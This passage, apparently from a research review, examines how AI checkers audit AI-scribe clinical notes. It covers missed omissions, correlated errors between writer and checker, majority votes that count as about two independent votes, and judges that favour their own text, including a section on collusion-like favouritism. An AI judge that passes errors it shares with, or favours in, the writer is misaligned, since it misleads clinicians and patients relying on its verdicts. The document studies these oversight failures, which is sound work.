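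The pipeline depends heavily on the rule about critical facts, because a note's average coverage barely changes when one fact in 38 is missing. The average was 95.3 percent for clean notes and 92.9 percent for notes with omissions. On a subset of the pairs, a cutoff based on the average caught 7.6 percent of the omissions, while the critical-fact rule caught 20.6 percent from the same verdicts and at the same rate of false alarms.

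The other version is a single prompt that GEPA had written in an earlier search. It instructs the judge to list the transcript's important facts and then check the note for each. The prompt looked useless at first because the judge had no room to reason and could not follow the instruction. When given room to reason, the judge gave nearly every clean note 10 out of 10, and the team decided to flag any lower score. A majority vote over three runs detected 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2 percent of the clean ones. One run costs about 5 cents a note and the three-run vote about 14 cents, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But the flag is only a low score and does not identify the missing fact.

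The evidence that listing facts causes the improvement is stronger for the pipeline than for the single prompt. When the team gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's fact list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. A plain judge with the same room to reason matched the single prompt on paired discrimination, but the team did not test whether it would also give clean notes a perfect score.

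The pipeline could also have done well partly because it resembles the test. It lists facts much as the team did when building the answer key, and it uses the same Claude model. Fox and colleagues respond that a much simpler recipe, with different prompts and GPT-5.4 listing the facts, ordered the pairs about as well. They also report that a physician, who did not know which checker had produced which result, agreed with the pipeline on all ten disputed notes. The simpler recipe is better evidence than the physician's review, since the physician was one of the authors and the authors sell evaluation tools.

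A checker that works only from a list of true facts can miss an invented line, because adding the line doesn't remove any true fact from the note. The pipeline's coverage score reached 0.66 on added and altered facts, and the pipeline would have no basis for flagging the false diabetes line in the invented visit. A clinic that used it would also need an ordinary judge. The single prompt avoids this problem because it also includes an instruction to check the note's statements against the transcript. It scored 0.98 on the same errors.

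Neither version can detect that a fact is missing from its usual place when it still appears elsewhere in the note, as when the examination section omits a finding that the diagnosis mentions. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7.0 percent), about the same rate at which it flags clean notes.

A clinician in a hurry may look only at the section where a fact belongs and miss a mention elsewhere in the note. The team built 61 pairs in which the note still mentioned the fact deleted from one section, and in 55 of them that mention was under a different heading. The checkers are arguably still right not to flag these deletions, since the note contains the fact. In 37 of the 61 pairs, the surviving mention was in the assessment and plan, where a clinician reading the whole note would probably find it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each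 section separately but have not yet tried it.

### What the rates mean for a thousand notes

The census confirmed an omission in 15.4 percent of scribe notes, which would be 154 in a batch of 1,000. If the pipeline performed as it did on the benchmark, it would catch about 38 of those notes, miss the other 116, and wrongly flag about 23 of the 846 notes without an omission.

Reading the 61 flagged notes would be worthwhile, since about three in five would have a real omission. But 116 of the 939 notes that passed would also have one. That is 12.4 percent, compared with 15.4 percent of all the notes before checking, so a pass from this checker should hardly change a clinic's confidence in a note. The single prompt would catch about 57 omissions and flag about 53 clean notes.

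These figures are only illustrative, because the benchmark rates do not transfer directly to real scribe output. Fox and colleagues also ran the checkers on 261 notes from the census, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the census had found no errors.

| Checker | Benchmark: omissions detected | Benchmark: false alarms | Scribe notes: omissions detected | Scribe notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
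| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The checkers raised more flags of every kind because real notes leave out more. The pipeline judged 2.0 facts absent per scribe note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the census's strict panel let through. At these rates, the pipeline would catch about 80 of the 154 omissions and flag about 190 other notes, so a clinic would need far more staff time to review the flags.

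A clinic can reduce false alarms by changing the cutoff. When the team flagged only scores below 8, the single prompt detected 32.2 percent of the scribe notes with omissions and had a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent. The right cutoff will differ between clinics. With the original cutoff, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30 to 71 percent depending on which company's scribe had written the notes. To set its own cutoff, a clinic would need a collection of notes it knows are complete.

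The most encouraging result on real notes is that the pipeline's flags usually identified the same missing fact as the census. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and the missing facts matched in 34 of those, judging by a rough comparison of the wording.

### Physicians and more favorable studies

People miss omissions too, but perhaps not more than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. If the same is true of clinical notes, omissions are especially hard for models, not for reviewers in general. But checking a message to a patient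 is a different task from checking a note, and Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the omissions in their benchmark physicians would catch. Since the physicians missed most errors of both kinds, a clinician's review before signing may not make up for a weak checker.

*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other studies in which AI checkers agreed closely with clinicians. One tested VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues that breaks a hospital summary into separate statements and searches the patient's record for support. It agreed with clinicians on 92.7 percent of statements when each was a full sentence and on 88.8 percent when a model had split the text into single claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5 percent of the single claims in AI-written text, and less often on human-written sentences. These are good results,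 but VeriFact checks only the statements in a summary, so it doesn't look for anything the summary leaves out.

Another system in the review used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade summaries of patients' records on the PDSQI-9, a set of nine quality measures. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.818, where 1 is perfect, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians. One of the nine measures is thoroughness, so missing information should lower a summary's score, but agreement could be strong across all nine measures and still be poor on that one.

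Another study in the review, by Diekmann and colleagues, did report the measures separately. It compared five open models' ratings of answers to patients' questions with clinicians' ratings. The models matched the clinicians' ratings of inappropriate or incorrect content 95.4 percent of the time on average, but their ratings of missing content only 68.2 percent. The models are old, but the difference is in the same direction as in the omission benchmark, and here independent clinicians supplied the labels.

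The best evidence that a judge can recognize incomplete text comes from the Mayo Clinic. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash assess 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a chatbot. The judge put 93.1 percent of them in the same category as physicians did. It also recognized 322 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered wrong. Those included incomplete answers, incorrect answers and replies to questions the chatbot should have declined, so the figure does not isolate omissions. The judge received approved medical guidance with each answer, which, like the pipeline's fact list, gave it something specific to look for. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* similarly has a jury of models check whether clinical summaries contain particular facts, and concludes that the jury can replicate expert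 judgment.

### Whether newer models do better

AbsenceBench, from June 2025, tested models that are now several generations old. The omission benchmark ran in July and August 2026, mainly on GPT-5.4. The team repeated some of the tests on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the results suggest the choice of model matters a good deal. With a plain prompt that asked for a score and mentioned completeness, Gemini detected 19.9 percent of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.1 percent of the clean ones. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 detected 4.7 percent and flagged slightly more of the clean notes than of the flawed ones.

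The pipeline's advantage is smaller with Gemini. On a subset of the notes, the pipeline with Gemini as its checker detected 22.1 percent of omissions and Gemini with the plain prompt detected 16.5 percent, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent. Some of Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 may come from its reasoning, which Google does not let users turn off. Gemini still did much better on false content than on omissions, with paired discrimination of 0.96 for added and altered facts and 0.68 for omissions.

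No published study appears to have rerun either benchmark on newer models. The nearest substitute, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), tested nine models on images from which an essential part of an object had been removed. The models correctly answered that the part was not visible in 39.6 to 70.1 percent of cases, while people did so in 97.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2 percent. On the unedited images, though, every model answered correctly at least 94 percent of the time. Models may fail on images for different reasons than on notes, such as assuming that a bicycle has two wheels, so the test cannot show how well they would check a clinical note.

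## How often two models make the same mistake

Even a checker that finds many errors may miss the particular ones its writer makes. The share of items still wrong after a check is the product of two numbers:

errors that survive = writer's error rate × checker's miss rate on the writer's errors

The miss rate is the chance that the checker passes an item the writer got wrong. If a scribe puts a false statement into 100 of every 1,000 notes and the checker passes 40 of those 100, the miss rate is 40 percent, and 4 percent of all notes still contain a false statement after the check. By definition, this calculation holds for any writer and any checker. The miss rate is hard to measure because someone has to know which items the writer got wrong.

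### Why average accuracy does not give the miss rate

A checker's accuracy is the share of all items it judges correctly. Most items are fine, so accuracy mainly reflects how the checker judges good ones. In the example above, a checker that passed every note would be 90 percent accurate without catching any of the bad notes.

A miss rate from someone else's test may not help either, because it depends on which model made the errors. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and checked one another's solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other surface-level mistakes, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. A hospital that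 tests its checker on an old scribe's errors could therefore greatly underestimate how many of the replacement scribe's errors the checker will miss.

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. On average, they accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than errors made by the other five, even when the source of the answer was hidden.

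Hiding the answer and having the checker solve the problem itself may not stop it from repeating the mistake. When Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong, the model made the same error, or a compatible one, 79.0 percent of the time. These models are small and reading a scan is unlike reading a transcript, so the percentages will not carry over to clinical notes. But the result is a reason not to treat a second attempt as an independent opinion.

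### The mathematics of false agreement

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied a simpler situation than an audit. Two models judge the same fixed list of claims without seeing each other's verdicts. False agreement occurs when both accept the same false claim.

Let p₁ be the share of false claims that one model accepts and p₂ the share that the other accepts. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if an error by one model says nothing about the other and positive if they tend to err on the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept, FA, is then

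FA = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap that comes from correlation. The two error rates also limit how large or small FA can be:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. They are certain to share some errors only if their error rates add up to more than 100 percent.

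Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent. The table shows how often both accept the same false claim as the correlation rises. In the table, 0.26 is the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from different families, and 0.36 is their average for pairs from the same family.

| Correlation (r) | False claims both models accept | Second model's miss rate on the first model's errors |
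|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, the first model is the writer. The second model accepts one false claim in 20 overall, but at a correlation of 0.26 it accepts more than one in five of those that the first model got wrong. The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example because the first model makes twice as many errors as the second, so the two cannot share all of them.

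### Fifteen models judging the same claims

The team tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They came from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five public datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, inferences from one text to another, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the sentiment of film reviews. Comparing the models in pairs on each dataset gave 498 results.

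The team measured each model's verdict in two ways. One was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other was the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Activations can contain information that the model's answer does not express, so two models that give the same wrong answer might still differ internally.

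Using probes to read the models' activations, instead of relying on the models' answers, reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims. (The answers leaned heavily toward yes, so the team first adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did. Without that adjustment, the figure for answers was 30.2 percent.) Almost all of the reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent, while the overlap due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percent. The correlation itself was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on labeled claims and the models answered without such training. Even so, disagreement between two probes exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

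Pairing models from different families helped even less. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Part of the explanation is that two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the team left them out, cross-family pairing lowered false agreement by 0.9 points with one type of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

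Choosing the least correlated pair of models can increase false agreement. On simple facts, that pair had a false-agreement rate of 4.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the best pair. On the passage questions, the rates were 12.8 and 6.3 percent. The least correlated models were also weaker, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of being less correlated.

Correlation can matter a lot, and it accounts for a larger share of false agreement when the two models are more accurate. It accounted for about half of the false agreement among these models, which made many errors. In the worked example, where both models are more accurate, it accounts for 1.7 of the 2.2 points, and lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes almost a quarter of the false agreement.

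Using a different family also appears to help when one model actually checks another's work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking improved results most when the checker and solver came from different families, and least when a model checked itself. Among cross-family pairs, the more the two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Family may therefore be a rough proxy for similarity, which a buyer could measure directly.

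### A test that needs no answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires someone to mark each claim true or false. Gorbett and colleagues avoided this by pairing claims with their opposites, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both, they share an error, and an auditor can count it without knowing which claim is true. The share of pairs in which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, which the team calls the consistency floor.

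The test misses consistent errors. If "smaller" is true, a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong about both, but it has given one yes and one no, just as a correct model would. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they both also accept the true one. The test detects only those six, so it sets a floor of 6 percent on the rate of shared errors. In the other four, the models appear to agree on the truth. No analysis of the same answers could find these errors, because the answers alone don't show which claim is true.

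The floor covers more of the false agreement when the models contradict themselves more often. For the models' own answers, it covered between 71 and 98 percent, depending on the dataset, but mostly because the models answered yes too often. With that bias removed, the range was 30 to 78 percent. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it covered as little as 5 percent on one dataset. In 73 percent of the false agreements on that dataset, both probes were wrong about both claims in the pair. The test is therefore weakest for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a clinic would most want.

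In the invented visit, an auditor could ask two models whether the doctor assessed the diabetes and, separately, whether the doctor did not assess it. If both models mistake the patient's passing remark for an assessment, they will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Those answers are consistent, so the test will miss the mistake. The auditor must also write pairs of statements in which exactly one is true. "The diabetes is stable" and "The diabetes is getting worse" would not work, because both are false if the diabetes is improving.

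An auditor can still decide which agreed claims to review first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked them by how close the less confident of the two probes was to rejecting the claim. In the top tenth of that ranking, 23.2 percent of the claims were false, compared with 10.2 percent of all agreed claims. However, the ranking requires access to the models' activations, which a clinic using a closed commercial product will not normally have.

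### Better models share more of their errors

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the models matched 42.3 percent of the time, and random choices would match 12.7 percent of the time.

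Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger. Accuracy had a separate effect. On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, over twice the effect of a shared company. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

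The team then used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers as wrong on the questions it had got wrong.

The 60 percent figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a miss rate. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, and in some cases the answer key may be wrong and the models right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined that last possibility for estimation questions, on which 15 small models tended to err on the same items and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the reference answers as possible mistakes, but removing them changed the models' average shared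 error by only 5.3 percent.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models averaged 66 percent accuracy on the same cases and had an error correlation of 0.20.

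If two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.56, the formula for false agreement gives about 4.8 percent of cases where both are wrong. Each judge would therefore repeat around 60 percent of the other's errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.6 percent of cases.

That estimate is fragile because an 8 percent error rate on 400 cases means only about 32 errors per judge. A few mistakes in the reference answers could explain much of the overlap. On a second dataset, though, the same judges were right only 71 percent of the time, which left many more errors to compare. The correlation there was 0.60.

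### Nine judges and about two votes

Because one checker may share the writer's errors, a clinic might add several more and take a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each item.

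A standard formula from survey research converts the correlation between judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Here k is the number of judges and r̄ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The formula gives k votes when r̄ = 0 and one vote when r̄ = 1. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

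The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 percent for independent judges. Prompting the models to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456.

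The ambiguity of many items explains little of this result, although it means that a "wrong" judge may only have sided with a minority of the people. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. People are not fully independent either, but Kohli estimates that ten of them would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

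The number of effective votes does not show whether a panel will do better than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 percent. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops did better together than any one of them alone, although they counted as only about 2.6 effective votes.

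For 98.4 percent of the questions in the legal test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. A clinic auditing its notes could instead have a person review any note that at least one checker flags. This would catch some errors that a majority vote would miss, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Using models from several companies does not reliably make a panel more independent. It seems to have helped in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. In Kohli's panel, however, the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies. Mixing strong and weak judges can add independence, but the panel may be less accurate than a few strong judges alone. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading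 ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. GPT, Claude and Grok alone had reached 93.3 percent.

A more promising approach is to measure how differently models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They then tested how well a compression program shrank two models' answers together, since answers with a similar structure compress better as a pair. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure produced about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of equal ability. The gain is modest, but the method needs no answer key, so a clinic could try it before buying.

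### What a scribe and its checker may share

None of these studies measured shared errors in clinical notes. Gorbett and colleagues also did not test one model judging another's text, where they think errors may correlate more. Applying these results to medical records is therefore an inference, but an AI scribe and its checker could plausibly make the same mistakes.

The simplest way for two models to make the same mistake is to rely on the same faulty transcript. If the speech-recognition software turns "ibuprofen" into "nifedipine", the note will match the transcript, and the checker will miss close to 100 percent of such errors, however different the two models are. If 30 of a scribe's 100 errors come from the transcript and the checker catches 80 percent of the other 70, it misses those 30 plus 14 others. Its overall miss rate is then 44 percent, more than double the 20 percent it would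 miss in a test with perfect transcripts. A second transcript from different software would expose some of these errors, though both programs could fail in a noisy room.

Both models may also lack the same context. If a specialist stopped a patient's metformin last week and nobody mentions it during the visit, a scribe and a checker that can't access the patient's record have no way to detect that "continue metformin" is wrong. Connecting only the checker to the record would make its errors less like the scribe's, while connecting both could create a new shared error if the record is out of date.

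Two models may also make the same coding mistake because they learned from similar material. Many notes list every chronic condition a patient has, whether or not the doctor dealt with it that day. A scribe and a checker that both learned from such notes may treat a listed condition as one the doctor managed, and so support a higher visit level. Both could also apply an outdated rule, such as counting the physical examination toward the visit level, which it no longer affects. A second transcript would not help with either error, but giving the checker the current rule and asking it to find the doctor's assessment in the transcript might.

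To find its checker's miss rate, a clinic would need to collect its own scribe's errors and count how many the checker passes. The pipeline that lists facts before checking a note missed 48.3 percent of the omissions confirmed in the census of three scribes. The true miss rate is probably higher, because models compiled that collection and any omission they all overlooked is absent from it. To find those omissions, people would have to compare the notes with the recordings without a model's list of suspected errors.

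## When the checker favours the writer

When a checker and a scribe are prone to the same mistakes, which is called error correlation, the scribe's errors can get through even if the checker examines every note equally carefully. But a checker can also pass errors that it has the evidence and the ability to find, because its training, use or ownership biases it toward the writer. This is a collusion-like failure, though it requires no agreement or intent.

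A checker can favour the writer in three ways. It may score text higher when the text resembles its own output. A developer may adjust the writer until the checker passes its notes. Or a single organisation may supply or pay for both systems and gain when notes pass. None of these requires the models to work together deliberately to evade oversight, which is a separate problem.

### Judges that prefer their own text

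Much of the research on self-preference builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The paper defines self-preference as a model scoring its own text above other text that people consider equally good. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. All three tended to prefer their own. The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but when two models each prefer their own summary of the same article over the other's, at least one of them must be wrong.

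The models could also often identify their own summaries. GPT-4 did so 73.5 percent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in line with the improvement. This suggests that models favor their own text because they recognize it. The models were crude judges, though. Llama 2 reversed 89 percent of its choices when the two summaries swapped places.

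If recognition were the whole problem, a clinic could solve it by buying its checker from another company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favor other models that make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question with how often they would do so by chance:

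similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 64 percent of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a confident answer counts differently from a near tie.

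Nine AI judges marked answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and only 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.

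Some of this favoritism is really correlated error, since a checker with no answer key will accept any wrong answer it would have given itself. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a checker is neutral because it has a different brand name from the writer.

### Newer tests, and a challenge to them

Current models still rank their own work higher than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four families answer 620 questions that practicing US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. For every answer, the team compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't count as biased merely for writing good answers.

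All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows one model from each family.

| Judge | Places higher it ranked its own answers | Competitors it ranked below its own answer | Average rank of its answers across all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
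| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first most often, which alone would make it look the most biased, but the other judges also liked its answers best. GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers first less often, but with much less support from the other judges.

Showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. The judges are therefore probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it offers. A model may also favour the same drug when it judges answers as when it writes them. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows how often the writer's own judge was right and the other seven wrong.

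In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran a test more like an audit. Judges decided whether a text met individual requirements, some of which a program could verify, such as "no commas". The team counted how often each judge wrongly passed a requirement that a text had failed. They divided the judge's rate for texts it had written itself by its rate for texts from unrelated models. At a ratio of 1.5, a judge that wrongly passes 10 percent of unrelated models' failures would wrongly pass 15 percent of its own.

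The ratios varied widely. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically clear for only two of them. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, but it judged 97 percent of all items correctly, so that ratio compares small numbers. On medical conversations, six judges were clearly easier on themselves and four were clearly harder. GPT-5 was again the most lenient toward itself, with a ratio of 1.54. The reference for the medical test was a majority vote of five models, so these ratios measure how a judge differs from other models, not from physicians.

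A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias on the writing instructions but did not remove it. Including good judges helped more than mixing families did.

Much of the bias found in earlier studies may be poor judgment. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that researchers usually look for self-preference on questions the judge got wrong, the ones it is least able to judge. As a control, they compared how often the judge chose its own bad answer over a better one with how often it chose another model's bad answer over the same better one on each such question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained after they subtracted the control.

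The control even reversed the original result on news summaries. In one collection, GPT-4 gave about half of its vote to its own inferior summaries, but about 18 percentage points more to other models' inferior summaries. Some larger models still showed a real preference for their own output. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4 percent of the time, 23.3 points more than in the control.

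Roytburg and colleagues tested older models than Ansari and colleagues did, and the two studies also differ in design. One keeps the judge the same and changes the author, while the other keeps the answer the same and changes the judge. The difference matters to a clinic choosing a checker. If a checker favours notes written by its own model family, a checker from another family should help. If it passes bad notes by any author because it cannot judge them, the clinic needs a better checker, and changing supplier may not help.

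### What happened with clinical text

Results for hospital documents are similar, and again it is hard to tell favouritism from weak judgment. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight models with clinicians at a German university hospital. One test used 35 pairs of discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay. In each pair, a person had written one summary and a Qwen model the other. Four clinicians compared them on five criteria, such as completeness and usefulness for care.

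The clinicians favored the human summary in 84.6 percent of comparisons and the AI summary in 7.4 percent, with the rest tied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the judge the team chose as closest to the clinicians, favored the AI summary in 33.7 percent. Using that judge in place of the clinicians changed the winner 41.7 percent of the time, though the sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 58 percent.

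Pakull and colleagues conclude that the judges all favour text that reads like a model's. They doubt that self-recognition is the main cause, because other judges favoured the Qwen summaries more than the Qwen model that wrote them did. This is plausible, but the evidence may have other explanations. A judge that picked at random would choose the model's summary half the time, so some of the gap may be noise. The team also measured the preference by swapping the order of the summaries. Every judge did better when the human summary came first, but a habit of choosing the first summary could produce much of the same pattern.

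The hospital's second relevant test asked judges to find errors in 710 sections of letters that explain cancer treatment recommendations to patients. The best judge missed 10 percent of the sections in which oncologists had marked a major or critical error (plausible range 5 to 18 percent), but it also raised many false alarms. The worst judge missed 87 percent. A Llama model had written the letters and no Llama model served as a judge, so the judges' preference for their own text cannot explain these misses.

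When gpt-oss-120b scored summaries of hospital reports, it also tended to rate their accuracy higher than clinicians did. The share of items it rated too high exceeded the share it rated too low by 63.8 percentage points, whereas random noise would have pushed ratings in both directions about equally. This bias is worrying in an auditor, whatever its cause, because it makes weak notes look acceptable. All six judges were models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the leading commercial models might do better.

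The CLEVER study gives weaker evidence that models favor their own work. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had physicians compare answers by GPT-4o with answers by two medical models, then had GPT-4o rank the same answers. Its ratings differed markedly from the physicians'. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have recognized and favored its own answers, but they did not test this, and the text gives no figures for the gap. The physicians also agreed poorly with one another about which answers were factual. On one comparison, their agreement was at most 0.14 for individual raters, where 1 is perfect, so GPT-4o's ratings could differ from theirs for many reasons other than bias.

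One large medical study, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), compared an AI agent's diagnoses with those of physicians and used a language model to judge whether each one matched the patient's recorded diagnosis. A physician who did not know the source of the diagnoses agreed with the judge in 96.5 percent of 200 cases. The judge showed no tendency to favor either the agent or the human for the 37 patients who had a diagnosis from both.

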